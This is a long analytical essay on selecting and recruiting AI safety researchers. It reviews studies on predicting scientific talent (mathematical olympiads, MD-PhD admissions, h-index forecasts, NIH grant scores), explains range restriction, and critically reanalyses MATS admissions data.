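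Alignment researchers have had a similar argument about their own field. In an online discussion about expanding it to 10,000 people, one participant expected exploration to decrease because large groups tend towards conformity. The same person reported that leading researchers often complained about dealing with so many newcomers who knew little about the problem. Others expected more people to bring more research agendas, and pointed to the many new research groups. The first participant agreed that groups were multiplying but thought nearly all their agendas were at least five years old. Nobody in the discussion counted agendas systematically, and people could reasonably disagree about what makes one new.

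### Entrants who do harm

In the calculations so far, the worst a recruit can do is contribute nothing. A person who recruited for workshops at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute between 2018 and 2020 described a worse outcome in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*. The recruiter's clearest effect was on a participant who at first seemed uninterested in AI safety and then decided to work on it. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning to work at OpenAI on capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. The recruiter still guessed that the workshops did more good than harm, but called such cases "paradoxical impact" and thought them disturbingly common.

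Kidd estimated that about 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at leading AI companies. Another 22% work on safety at for-profit companies. Some critics consider this work harmful too, because it may help those companies sell more powerful systems.

MATS guessed in 2023 that one additional typical participant working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. It also thought most of its participants would have worked in AI anyway, since the typical one was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. If both guesses are right, a few recruits who move to capabilities offset little of the good done by the others.

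But MATS's guess compares typical people, which is a poor guide when impact is heavy-tailed, because the average harm could depend on one person who starts a new company or makes an important technical advance. Habryka said the most prominent founders to come out of AI safety are arguably those of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, all of which build the systems the field worries about. Kidd preferred to count the founders of research and training organisations. He thought it hard for a start-up to do serious harm when so much of the economy is already pushing AI forward, though he made an exception for a new frontier AI company.

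Another commenter used this to question the analogy with start-up investing. Investors can back many long shots because they can't lose more than they put in. In AI safety, the harm from one failure can far exceed the grant that funded it, so backing risky people isn't automatically beneficial on average.

Wider variation among recruits can therefore improve the best result while reducing the total. For example, a field might have 100 people, each with a 1% chance of contributing 100 units and a 99% chance of contributing one. It then admits 100 newcomers whose contributions vary more. Each newcomer has a 1% chance of contributing 200 units, a 2% chance of doing 200 units of harm, and a 97% chance of contributing one.

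| | Original 100 people | With 100 newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one contribution of 100 or more | 63% | 87% |
| Expected best contribution | 64 | 150 |
| Expected total | 199 | 96 |

The expected best contribution more than doubles, while the expected total falls by half. Someone who looked only at the field's greatest successes would think the expansion had succeeded. For a field that aims to prevent catastrophe, the total is usually the better measure, because researchers can't ignore a more dangerous AI system the way they can ignore a weak idea.

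The answer depends heavily on how likely serious harm is. In this example, the newcomers raise the expected total only if each has less than about a 1.5% chance of doing serious harm. Kidd's 2% is not an estimate of that chance, because an ordinary capabilities researcher probably does far less harm than an exceptional safety researcher does good.

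## Whether exceptional researchers can be recognised early

Much of the downside of wider recruitment comes from newcomers who take up mentors' time and then achieve little or do harm. Selectors could avoid most of it if they could tell early who would do exceptional work. Researchers outside AI safety have looked for early signs in schoolchildren, applicants to research training, young scientists and grant applicants.

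### Mathematical talent at school

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives high-school students six hard problems, worth 42 points in all. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000, and counted their mathematical publications and citations up to 2015. Their average score was 16 points, with a standard deviation of 11. The table shows how later achievements rose with the score among contestants from the same country and year. The last column scales the one-point estimate to one standard deviation.

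| Later achievement | All contestants | One more point | Eleven more points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD in mathematics | 22% | +1 percentage point | +11 points |
| Publications | – | +2.6% | about +33% |
| Citations | – | +4.3% | about +59% |
| Speaker at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 1% | +0.1 points | +1.1 points |
| Fields medal | 0.2% | +0.03 points | +0.3 points |

Scores on the hardest olympiad problems predicted later achievements better than scores on the easier ones. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as people with a PhD from one of the ten leading departments. This ratio is very imprecise because only about nine contestants won the medal, but even a much lower ratio would make olympiad results informative.

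Mathematical olympiads are probably close to the best case for early recognition, because the contest and the career both consist largely of solving mathematical problems. Agarwal and Gaule point out, however, that researchers must also form concepts and hypotheses, and that olympiad problems are known to have solutions. Still, most contestants did not go on to a PhD in mathematics.

Some of those who left mathematics might have stayed if they had been born elsewhere. Contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to take a PhD than contestants from high-income countries with the same score. They also published 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule found no sign that medallists from poorer countries had moved into other academic subjects or visible jobs in industry instead. They estimate that contestants overall would have received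 17% more citations if those from low- and middle-income countries had done as well as those from high-income countries.

Students in poorer countries may train harder for the olympiad because a medal can get them into a good university. If so, their scores overstate their ability relative to other contestants. But if the gap in research output comes from weaker universities and a lack of money, their scores indicate research they could have done with more support. Agarwal and Gaule cannot separate the two explanations. The second should matter more to a fellowship that offers money and training, because its support could then change the outcome.

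Unlike the missing inventors described by Bell and colleagues, most of whom had never met an inventor, these contestants had already proved themselves in an international competition. Many still did not stay in mathematics, so identifying talented people is only part of the task.

### Young stars and adult stars

A review of sport, chess, music and science seems to point the other way. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) combined 19 datasets covering 34,839 adults who had reached the top internationally, and concluded that exceptional young performers and exceptional adults are largely different people. Among athletes, 82% of those who competed internationally as juniors did not reach that level as adults, and 72% of those who competed internationally as adults had not done so as juniors.

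Güllich and colleagues combine such figures into a single measure of overlap, which is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either. If P is the share of young stars who become adult stars, and R is the share of adult stars who were young stars, then

overlap = 1 / (1/P + 1/R − 1)

For the athletes, P is 18% and R is 28%, so the overlap is about 12%. The claim that the two groups are "nearly 90%" different is based on this overlap. The difference is about the same between the world's top ten chess players under 14 and the top ten adults.

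On this measure, the early and later groups of top performers can look almost unrelated even when early performance is a good guide to later performance. Suppose that early and later performance both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. Only about 13% of the people in the top 1% at one stage are then in the top 1% at the other. This makes the groups 93% different, meaning that 93% of the people in at least one group are not in both. Yet someone in the early top 1% is 13 times as likely as the average person to be in the later top 1%.

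The measure also depends on the sizes of the groups. Güllich and colleagues used data from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, a long-running American project that identifies children with exceptional reasoning ability at about age 12 and follows them into adulthood. They compared 2,329 people who had been in the top 1% as children with the top 5% of earners in their mid-thirties, and report that the two groups are 99% different. But there are five times as many people in the top 5% as in the top 1%, so the groups would have been 80% different even if every child had become a top earner. If ability had no connection with pay, they would have been 99.2% different.

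The result therefore suggests a weak connection between childhood ability and very high pay. But it is poor evidence about research, because an outstanding mathematician at a university may never reach the top 5% of earners.

The data on athletes show how the review fits with the olympiad results. Fewer than 1% of young athletes compete in international junior championships, but their odds of reaching the senior ones are 49 times those of everyone else. Suppose a country has 100,000 young athletes, of whom 1,000 compete internationally as juniors. At the rates above, 180 of these will compete internationally as adults. About 460 of the other 99,000 will too, a success rate of less than 0.5%. A selector who supported only the 1,000 junior internationals would be backing 1% of the athletes and would find 28% of the future adult internationals, but miss the other 72%.

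Early success can thus be an excellent reason to take someone, but its absence is a poor reason to turn someone away. Agarwal and Gaule also stress that people can become good mathematicians without doing well at olympiads. Brooke Macnamara, a co-author of the review, told Purdue University that many early top performers do keep performing well.

The review also makes a stronger claim, that the very best adults had been *worse* than their nearest rivals when young. Early in their careers, 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry ranked lower for citations than 1,595 nominees who never won. Another study compared 45 German laureates with 307 winners of the country's highest science award. The laureates were less likely to have held a scholarship as students, took longer to become professors and had worked in a wider range of fields. Chess players who ranked in the world's top three as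 adults had been 62 rating points weaker at age 14 than those who ranked fourth to tenth. With that gap, the stronger player would expect to score about 59% against the other.

The chess comparison rests on only 24 players, and all of these studies compare people who eventually reached the top or came very close. A recruiter choosing among ordinary applicants faces a different problem. Güllich and colleagues themselves note that many of the best adults were already ahead of most of their peers when young.

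Selection might also have created the negative relationship among the scientists. If early fame helps people get nominated for a Nobel prize, nominees without it must have done especially good work later. Early and later success could then be negatively related among nominees even if they are positively related among scientists in general. Güllich and colleagues prefer explanations based on how people develop, such as that people who try several disciplines are more likely to find one that suits them.

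### Admission to research training

Combined MD-PhD programmes train doctors for careers in research, and about 700 of the 1,800 people who apply each year in the United States enrol. In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2025) asked whether applicants' records predicted their later careers. They linked a 2015 survey of 4,659 alumni from 80 programmes to data on each person's college grades, Medical College Admission Test (MCAT) scores, personal details and years between college and medical school. All the alumni had finished their postgraduate training.

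Brass and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 70% of the alumni and tested it on the other 30%. One of their measures was the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen successful alumnus a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Random guessing would give 0.5, and they set 0.70 as the lowest acceptable value.

The model could not predict who would finish within eight years, who would choose a medical speciality that suits researchers, or who would work at a university, research institute or similar workplace. Among those who did, it could not predict who would spend at least half their time on research. Comparing only the top and bottom fifths by grades or test scores did not help.

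Brass and colleagues had fuller records for 593 students at the University of Pennsylvania and the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, 70 of whom had left without completing both degrees. These records included the admissions committee's overall score, which took interviews into account. Even with that score, the model could not predict who would leave. Grades, test scores and the other application data also did not predict how many papers students published during their PhDs or how prestigious the journals were.

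The study gives serious reason not to choose among admitted students by small differences in grades. But it doesn't show whether anyone could have recognised the exceptional researchers early, because it measured where people worked and how they spent their time. About 80% of the alumni counted as successes by workplace, which is too many for that measure to identify the exceptional ones.

A threshold of 0.70 also rules out signals that might still be useful. If 80% of people succeed, a signal with a correlation of 0.3 to the underlying chance of success scores only about 0.65. Alumni in research-oriented workplaces had different average MCAT scores from other alumni, but the two groups overlapped so much that the scores were useless for judging individuals.

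*Validity of the Medical College Admission Test for predicting MD–PhD student outcomes* reports similar findings for students who enrolled at Vanderbilt University over a 40-year period. The test did not effectively predict their graduate grades, publications, time to finish the PhD or first independent position. Like the study by Brass and colleagues, it had no outcomes for rejected applicants.

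### The first years of a research career

Once people have begun to publish, selectors can use their track record. Acuna, Allesina and Kording (2012), in *Predicting scientific success*, proposed a formula for a scientist's future h-index, the combined count of papers and citations that Sinatra's team also tried to forecast. It uses five numbers:

- the current h-index
- the square root of the number of papers
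- the years since the first paper
- the number of different journals
- the number of papers in leading journals

According to Northwestern University's *Predicting the Future Success of Scientists* (2012), the formula was based on 3,293 scientists, 3,085 of them neuroscientists. It was meant for people five to 15 years past their first paper, roughly the level of an assistant professor.

Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science*, tested the formula on 762 physicists, biologists and mathematicians. When they pooled all career stages, it seemed to work very well, accounting for about 75% of the variation in the h-index fifteen years ahead among both prominent physicists and prominent biologists.

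They argue that much of this accuracy is an illusion, because an h-index can't go down. Suppose that everybody's h-index rises each year by a random amount, with the same average and the same variance v for everyone, and that each year's rise is independent of the others. Nobody is then more promising than anyone else. After t years, the variance of the h-index is tv, and after a further d years it is (t + d)v. The two values share the rises of the first t years, so their covariance is tv, and their correlation is

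tv / √(tv × (t + d)v) = √(t / (t + d))

A forecast accounts for a share of the variation equal to the square of the correlation, or t/(t + d). Ten years into a career, a five-year forecast therefore accounts for 67% of the variation, even though it contains no information about who will do better in those five years. Penner and colleagues also built careers by drawing yearly rises at random from real ones, and forecasts for these artificial careers looked even more accurate than the formula did for real scientists.

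The same equation partly explains why forecasts for young researchers are worse. By this mechanism alone, a ten-year forecast made three years into a career would account for only 23% of the variation. The formula accounted for 63% among the biologists, so they must have differed in some lasting way, perhaps in how much they published.

In their commentary *The case for caution in predicting scientists' future impact*, Penner and Pan (2013) accept that the formula predicts reasonably well up to about six years ahead across all career stages combined. It does much worse for people in the first three years after their first paper, who are more like fellowship applicants.

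Penner and colleagues then tried to predict only the future rise in the h-index, which removes the built-in correlation. Accuracy fell considerably, and it was much lower for young researchers than for prominent ones. Because new citations to old papers can still raise the h-index, they also compared separate five-year periods, counting only the citations that papers received in the period they were published. The first five years of a career had a low but significant correlation with the next five among prominent physicists, and a much smaller one among young researchers.

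Recruiters mainly care about a researcher's future work, which is the hardest part to forecast. Mazloumian (2012), in *Predicting Scholars' Scientific Impact*, found that citations to a scientist's published papers can be predicted accurately, but citations to their future papers can hardly be predicted at all. Penner and colleagues are slightly more optimistic, though they note that their sample left out people who did little important work and quit.

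Acuna defended the formula in Nature's *Divinations of academic success may be flawed* (2013). He said it did better than the current h-index alone, which committees were already using, and that other groups of scientists would need their own versions. The same article mentions a calculation that did equally well by assuming people would keep publishing and being cited at their recent rate.

*Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers* reaches a more confident conclusion from eight scientific fields. It uses circumstances early in a career to predict which quarter of the group a researcher will be in 10 to 20 years after starting, ranked by h-index or citations. But everyone in the sample had already become prominent, and a selector has to choose people before knowing who will. The early circumstances that predict success may also be advantages that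 helped cause it.

Small studies of junior researchers can be inconclusive even when they seem to show no effect. *Prediction of junior faculty success in biomedical research* found that academics at the University of Nevada, Reno who later succeeded had an average h-index of 12.0 at the start, against 10.7 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but the standard errors were so large that the true difference could have been anywhere from about −2 to +5.

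The results for track records fit the Q model, which implied that it takes more than a few papers to estimate a scientist's typical impact. A few early papers contain some information, but much less than the forecasts first suggested.

### Grant proposals

Reviewers of grant proposals have more information, since they see both a record and a plan. Boston University's *Does Peer Review Really Work?* describes a study by the economists Leila Agha and Danielle Li of whether reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) picked out the best proposals or just favoured famous scientists. The study used more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. Each had a percentile score ranking it among the applications reviewed by the same committee, with low scores being best.

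Better scores went with better results, even when Li and Agha compared applicants with similar publication records, previous grants, institutions and career stages. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, went with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications, 14% fewer patents building on the work, and about 22% fewer papers among the 0.1% most cited of their year. Reviewers evidently saw something in the proposals that was not on the applicants' CVs, and it predicted rare successes at least as well as ordinary ones.

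*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. It kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH's usual cut-off for funding is seldom more lenient. Within this group, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations, a correlation of 0.09. If the NIH could afford only half of these grants and chose them by score, a grant in the more-cited half would have a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

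Both conclusions can be true, because a signal may be nearly useless for judging one grant and still matter on average. In Fang and colleagues' data, each extra percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations. A grant with a score of 18 would therefore get, on average, about 150 fewer citations than a grant with a score of 2, a gap larger than the median grant's total of 128. The correlation is still weak because citations vary so much between grants with the same score.

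Those 150 citations overstate the reviewers' skill, because recent grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha adjusted for the year, and their estimate implies a difference in citations of between a fifth and a quarter over the same 16 points. That difference should matter to a funder that gives out billions of dollars, but an applicant who narrowly misses the cut-off can still reasonably attribute it to bad luck.

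### When only the selected people are observed

Most of these studies share a problem called range restriction. A correlation gets weaker when a study includes only people who were selected for doing well on the signal. Height, for example, strongly predicts basketball ability in the general population, but predicts it much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall because coaches have already selected for height.

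If the signal and later performance both follow bell curves, the correlation among the selected people is

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the predictive validity, meaning the correlation among all applicants. The letter u stands for the spread of the signal among the selected people as a fraction of its spread among all applicants.

Suppose a programme admits the top 5% of applicants by a signal with a validity of 0.5. The standard deviation of their scores is only 0.372 times that of the whole pool. The numerator is 0.5 × 0.372 = 0.186 and the denominator is √(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.138) = 0.886, so r′, the signal's validity among those admitted, is 0.21. A fairly good signal will therefore look weak when the programme follows up its own participants.

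| People selected by the signal | Validity 0.3 appears as | Validity 0.5 appears as | Validity 0.7 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Top 20% | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Top 5% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Top 1% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

A weak correlation is also harder to detect. A study needs about 30 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, but about 175 for a correlation of 0.21, which is more than most training programmes take in a year.

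Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, give a classic example from pilot training. Scores on a test used by the psychologist Robert Thorndike correlated at 0.64 with completing the course, but at only 0.18 among the 13% of candidates with the highest scores. The formula gives 0.34 for this group, so other factors must have lowered the correlation further. One may be that nearly everyone with a high score passed, which left little variation to predict.

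NIH funding is similarly selective. The NIH funded 17% of 39,337 applications in 2007 and 2008, and 97% of the funded applications had scores in the best 30%. Officials chose about 15% of the funded projects out of order because they thought those proposals stood out despite their worse scores, and they often negotiated improvements. The poorly scored grants in the data are therefore better than typical proposals with such scores, which makes the scores look less informative than they were. Lindner and Nakamura conclude that studies of funded grants can't properly test peer review, and that a fair test would have to fund applications at random from the whole range of scores. Both worked for the part of the NIH that runs the reviews, but their statistical point is sound.

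Range restriction could account for much of the weak correlation that Fang and colleagues reported. They looked only at the top fifth of applications, and they used raw citation counts, whose heavy tail lowers the correlation further. If impact is lognormal with σ = 1.5 and scores correlate at 0.3 with log impact across all applications, the correlation with raw impact in the top fifth is 0.09, which matches what they observed. A correlation of 0.3 is modest, but selecting on such scores is still far better than a lottery.

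The MD-PhD results are harder to explain this way. Selection was milder, since programmes enrolled more than a third of applicants, and alumni's college grades ranged from 2.09 to 4.00. If grades had a validity of 0.5 and programmes had taken the best 39% by grades, a correlation of about 0.30 should have remained. But committees also consider other strengths, and an applicant with poor grades gets in only if something else is impressive, such as unusual research experience. This can hide the value of grades among those admitted. Range restriction and compensation for poor grades by other strengths may explain part of the null result, but it's also quite possible that grades and MCAT scores have little to do with who stays in research.

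Forecasts of the h-index are inflated because they use a total that can only rise, not because of range restriction. Range restriction may have weakened some of Penner's other correlations, because the prominent scientists he studied had all been chosen for their success. The olympiad results probably understate how well mathematical talent predicts achievement among teenagers in general, since every contestant had already won a place on a national team.

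### Ruling out weak candidates and ranking strong ones

Agha describes a common criticism of peer review, that it can weed out weak proposals but isn't very good at finding path-breaking ones. Fang and colleagues similarly say there is general agreement that reviewers can tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones. Their data can't test this directly, because the NIH did not fund the flawed ones.

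Simple statistics give a reason to expect the pattern. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a programme and ten of them will turn out to be exceptional, meaning in the top 1% for later impact. The table shows how many of the ten a selector can expect to keep.

| Applicants kept | Chosen at random | Validity 0.3 | Validity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 5 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Top 200 | 2 | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| Top 50 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
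| Top 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

With a validity of 0.5, the selector can reject half the applicants and lose, on average, fewer than one of the ten exceptional people. But someone who uses the same scores to name the ten in advance will get only one or two right, because so many people who are merely good score as high as the exceptional ones.

Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could save time by identifying the best 20% of proposals and then choosing among these at random or according to the funder's priorities. The table shows that choosing at random at that point would select fewer exceptional people. With a validity of 0.5, drawing 50 people at random from the top 200 yields 1.8 exceptional people on average, compared with 3.6 from taking the 50 highest scorers. With a validity of 0.3, the figures are 1.2 and 1.9. Ranking the strong applicants is therefore still worth some effort,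 even though a programme with 50 places would miss most of the exceptional people who applied.

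## What selection by AI safety programmes has predicted

AI safety programmes have much less evidence about their selection of people than medical schools or science funders do. Most of it comes from MATS (2026), an analysis of admissions to MATS dated 10 May 2026. Its 31 short reports cover applications, mentors' ratings and later publications, and were written to improve selection for the autumn 2026 cohort.

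The analysis names no author, and MATS doesn't seem to have announced it, but it uses internal records that an outsider would be unlikely to have. An AI tool probably did much of the work, since the notes refer to CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. The text sometimes contradicts the tables, which are probably more reliable. For example, MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes a growing share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's, but its table shows that share falling from 44% to 35%.

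### Who reached the mentors

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, numbered 10.0. In the first stage, applicants described their background and chose one or more research tracks, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. In the second, a language model graded the remaining applications. For the empirical track, which about three quarters of applicants chose, MATS combined the grades into one score:

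composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Roughly the top 600 reached the last stage, where they applied to "streams", each run by one or more mentors. Each stream reviewed its applicants and ranked the ones it wanted. MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 original applicants, and put another 63 people on a waiting list.

MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* counts an applicant as successful if at least one stream ranked them. It reports the AUC (area under the curve), which Brass and colleagues also used for MD-PhD alumni. The AUC is the chance that a random successful applicant outscores a random unsuccessful one, so a useless score has an AUC of 0.5. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUC of 0.7 means the group averages are about three quarters of a standard deviation apart.

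The composite had an AUC of 0.82 across all empirical applicants. That figure is partly circular, because a low composite kept most people from reaching a stream. Among the 791 empirical applicants who reached the last stage, some by other routes, the AUC was 0.68. The last column of the table is corrected in the same way.

| Composite score | Applicants | Reached the last stage | Ranked by a stream | Ranked, of those who reached the last stage |
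|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 336 | 16% | 0.9% | 5% |
| Second fifth | 337 | 30% | 2.7% | 9% |
| Middle fifth | 337 | 31% | 3.0% | 10% |
| Fourth fifth | 335 | 58% | 8.4% | 14% |
| Highest fifth | 338 | almost 100% | 29% | 29% |

By MATS's own figures, 22 of the 147 people whom streams ranked (15%) came from the bottom 60% of the pool, a group that MATS concludes had essentially no chance. A strict cut-off at that level would have spared the streams from reading 260 applications, but it would also have excluded those 22 people.

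MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* examines the exceptions that came from special arrangements. MATS let through 14 applicants whom the composite would have rejected, because they scored in the top 10% on a coding test. Streams ranked five of them, and none of the 14 regular entrants with the lowest composites. This comparison is lopsided, although MATS takes it as clear evidence that the exception was worthwhile. The 14 regular entrants averaged a composite of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the coding group averaged 2.55, slightly above the average for the whole last stage. Streams ranked 19% of everyone at that stage, and at that rate they would rank five or more out of 14 by chance about one time in ten.

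Another group had already trained with Neel Nanda, a mentor who runs his own selection process alongside the main one. Streams ranked five of the nine trainees who had passed the second stage and eight of the 14 who had failed it, so the composite made no visible difference to their chances of being ranked. Nanda may have ranked many of them himself. He could have seen ability that an application doesn't show, or he could have preferred people he knew. It is impossible to tell which without later results for these trainees.

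### A test of research taste

Many empirical streams also asked applicants to take a test of research taste, the ability to tell a promising line of research from a poor one. In the test, applicants evaluate a hypothetical research direction in a scenario about nanobots. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* gives results for 393 people who took the test.

| Grade on the test | People | Ranked by a stream |
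|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Cheated with AI tools | 24 | 12% |

The test's AUC was 0.63, about the same as the composite's in this group. Test scores had almost no correlation with the composite (0.03), so the two seem to measure different things. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that using both raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.67, though the confidence interval for the improvement just includes zero.

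The test may well measure something useful, but an AUC for rankings can't show that it does. The streams that asked for the test presumably looked at the results before deciding. In that case the AUC partly measures how much weight mentors gave the test, and it would be above 0.5 even if research taste were unrelated to doing good research. MATS had no ratings of how the 2026 fellows performed, because their programme had only just started.

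### The coding test and mentors' ratings

For earlier cohorts, MATS can compare what got people in with how their mentors later rated them. The clearest result concerns a coding test from the company CodeSignal. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* mentions a plan to check more applicants' software engineering ability before admission, and cohorts 7.0 to 9.0 all took the same version of the test. The table gives the results from MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*

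| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows with both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

Applicants who did well on the test were much more likely to be admitted, but they got no better ratings than other fellows. Across the three cohorts pooled together, the correlation between test scores and ratings was about −0.09 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.23 to +0.05). MATS recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

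These correlations cover only the people MATS admitted, which weakens them through range restriction. Fellows with poor coding scores also needed other strengths to get in, which lowers the correlations further. Suppose MATS admits one applicant in ten, its overall judgement has a validity of 0.5, and coding scores are about as strongly related to admission as they were in these cohorts. A coding test with a validity of 0.2 among all applicants would then show a correlation of only 0.03 among fellows. The data are therefore consistent with either a useless test or a slightly useful one. A validity of 0.3 would leave a correlation of about 0.15, which is implausibly high given the three cohorts' combined results.

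Mentors rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and alignment with the programme's mission. MATS found that the coding test didn't reliably predict any of these ratings, but in all three cohorts, fellows with better coding scores tended to get lower ratings for mission alignment, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. Perhaps strong programmers tend to care less about the mission. Or perhaps MATS admitted weaker programmers only when they cared about it a great deal, which would create the same pattern among fellows even if the two traits were unrelated among applicants.

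### Everything in the application

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports the share of the variance in mentors' ratings explained by many application features together, including coding scores, education and experience. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, the features also include human reviewers' marks for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation.

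Even when no feature has any predictive value, a regression with k features and n people explains on average k/(n − 1) of the variance. MATS seems to have used five features for cohort 7.0 and nine for the other two cohorts. The last column of the table applies the standard correction for the number of features.

| Cohort | Fellows | Variance explained | Expected from useless features | After correction |
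|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 8% | 9% | none |
| 8.0 | 67 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| 9.0 | 55 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

MATS sums this up as "at most ~25%", but its own figure for cohort 8.0 is higher. Another MATS overview, *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, lists 37 and 58 fellows for the first two cohorts instead of 57 and 67.

The corrected figures for the last two cohorts correspond to correlations of 0.48 and 0.34. Those would be respectable for any selection signal, and the correlations could be higher among all applicants. But both figures measure how well a formula fits the same people it was derived from. No feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts, so a formula based on one cohort would probably do worse on the next.

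MATS infers that it can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking applicants within the top fifth is largely guesswork. That may be true, and critics of peer review say something similar about grants. However, these data don't show whether MATS can identify people who are unlikely to succeed, because mentors never rated the applicants it rejected.

Much of the predictive power appears to have come from the reviewers' marks. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, the four marks explained 16% of the variance in ratings in cohort 8.0 and 18% in cohort 9.0, or about 12% in both after the correction. A language model's sorting of applicants' experience into "familiar", "applied" and "expert" explained 5% and 6%, hardly more than useless features would. The comparison leaves out most of the grading that the language model did in 2026,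 so the full system may predict better. But MATS moved to automated grading at the second stage before anyone had shown that the new grades predict performance as well as the human ones.

References added little predictive value. In cohort 9.0, according to MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, fellows with a reference from an AI safety organisation had an average rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the others, but such a reference explained no further variation in the ratings once MATS took the reviewers' marks into account. Fellows with a reference from an academic in AI or machine learning averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for those without one, which fits employers' complaint that professors praise all their students.

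### What the ratings measure

The reports treat mentors' ratings as the standard of success, but a rating mostly reflects one person's general impression. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single dimension accounts for 60 to 69% of the variation across the four rating scales, depending on the cohort. If the scales were unrelated, the figure would be near 25%. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good opinion of someone in one respect raises their other marks. It could also mean that fellows who are good at one part of research tend to be good at the others.

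Each fellow writes a research plan during the programme, and reviewers' scores for these plans agreed little with mentors' ratings. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations between the two of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0. In every cohort, the plan scores also had close to zero correlation with the number of papers published later. Since two assessments of work done in the same few months hardly agree, an application form is unlikely to predict either of them well.

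One stream, run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI, sent some applicants a five-hour research-engineering test that MATS had no part in designing, and 87 completed it. In MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, correlations with the results were also weak, at 0.05 for the composite and 0.15 for the coding test. Both confidence intervals include zero and extend above 0.25. The applicants had also passed several rounds of selection by then, so their composites were fairly similar.

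### Predicting publications

MATS used the same kinds of application data to predict which fellows would publish at least one paper after the programme, an outcome that doesn't depend on a mentor's opinion. It reports AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78. These look much better than the results for ratings, but MATS tested each formula on the same people it had used to build it, and warns that the AUCs would be lower for new people.

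The problem is worse than that warning suggests because the groups are so small. The last column below gives a rough estimate of the in-sample AUC that useless features would produce in groups of the same size, assuming five features for cohorts 6.0 and 7.0 and nine for cohorts 8.0 and 9.0.

| Cohort | Fellows | Fellows who published | AUC | AUC from useless features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
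| 7.0 | 26 | 18 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The exact values depend on how MATS fitted the formulas, but the reported AUCs are no higher than random data could produce, so they are almost no evidence that applications predict publication. Applications probably do predict it to some extent, since one of the features is a reviewer's mark for the applicant's previous publications, and MATS found that this mark contributed the most in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0. A fair test would build the formula on one cohort and try it on the next.

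Even a successful prediction wouldn't show whether MATS had found good researchers or helped them get ahead. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd said alumni do well partly because they leave with references from leading advisers. In a 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 78% said one of their publications possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without the programme. Some of the people MATS rejected might have published as much with the same help. Their later papers are public, so MATS could at least count them, ideally for applicants who narrowly missed a place.

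None of these measures covers long-run impact. Most fellows in the data finished within the past two years, and the exceptional contributions that matter in a heavy-tailed field may take much longer to recognise. A group of 50 or 60 fellows would also probably include at most one person from the top 1%, and a signal could predict ratings well but still miss that person.

### Whether the fellows are getting better

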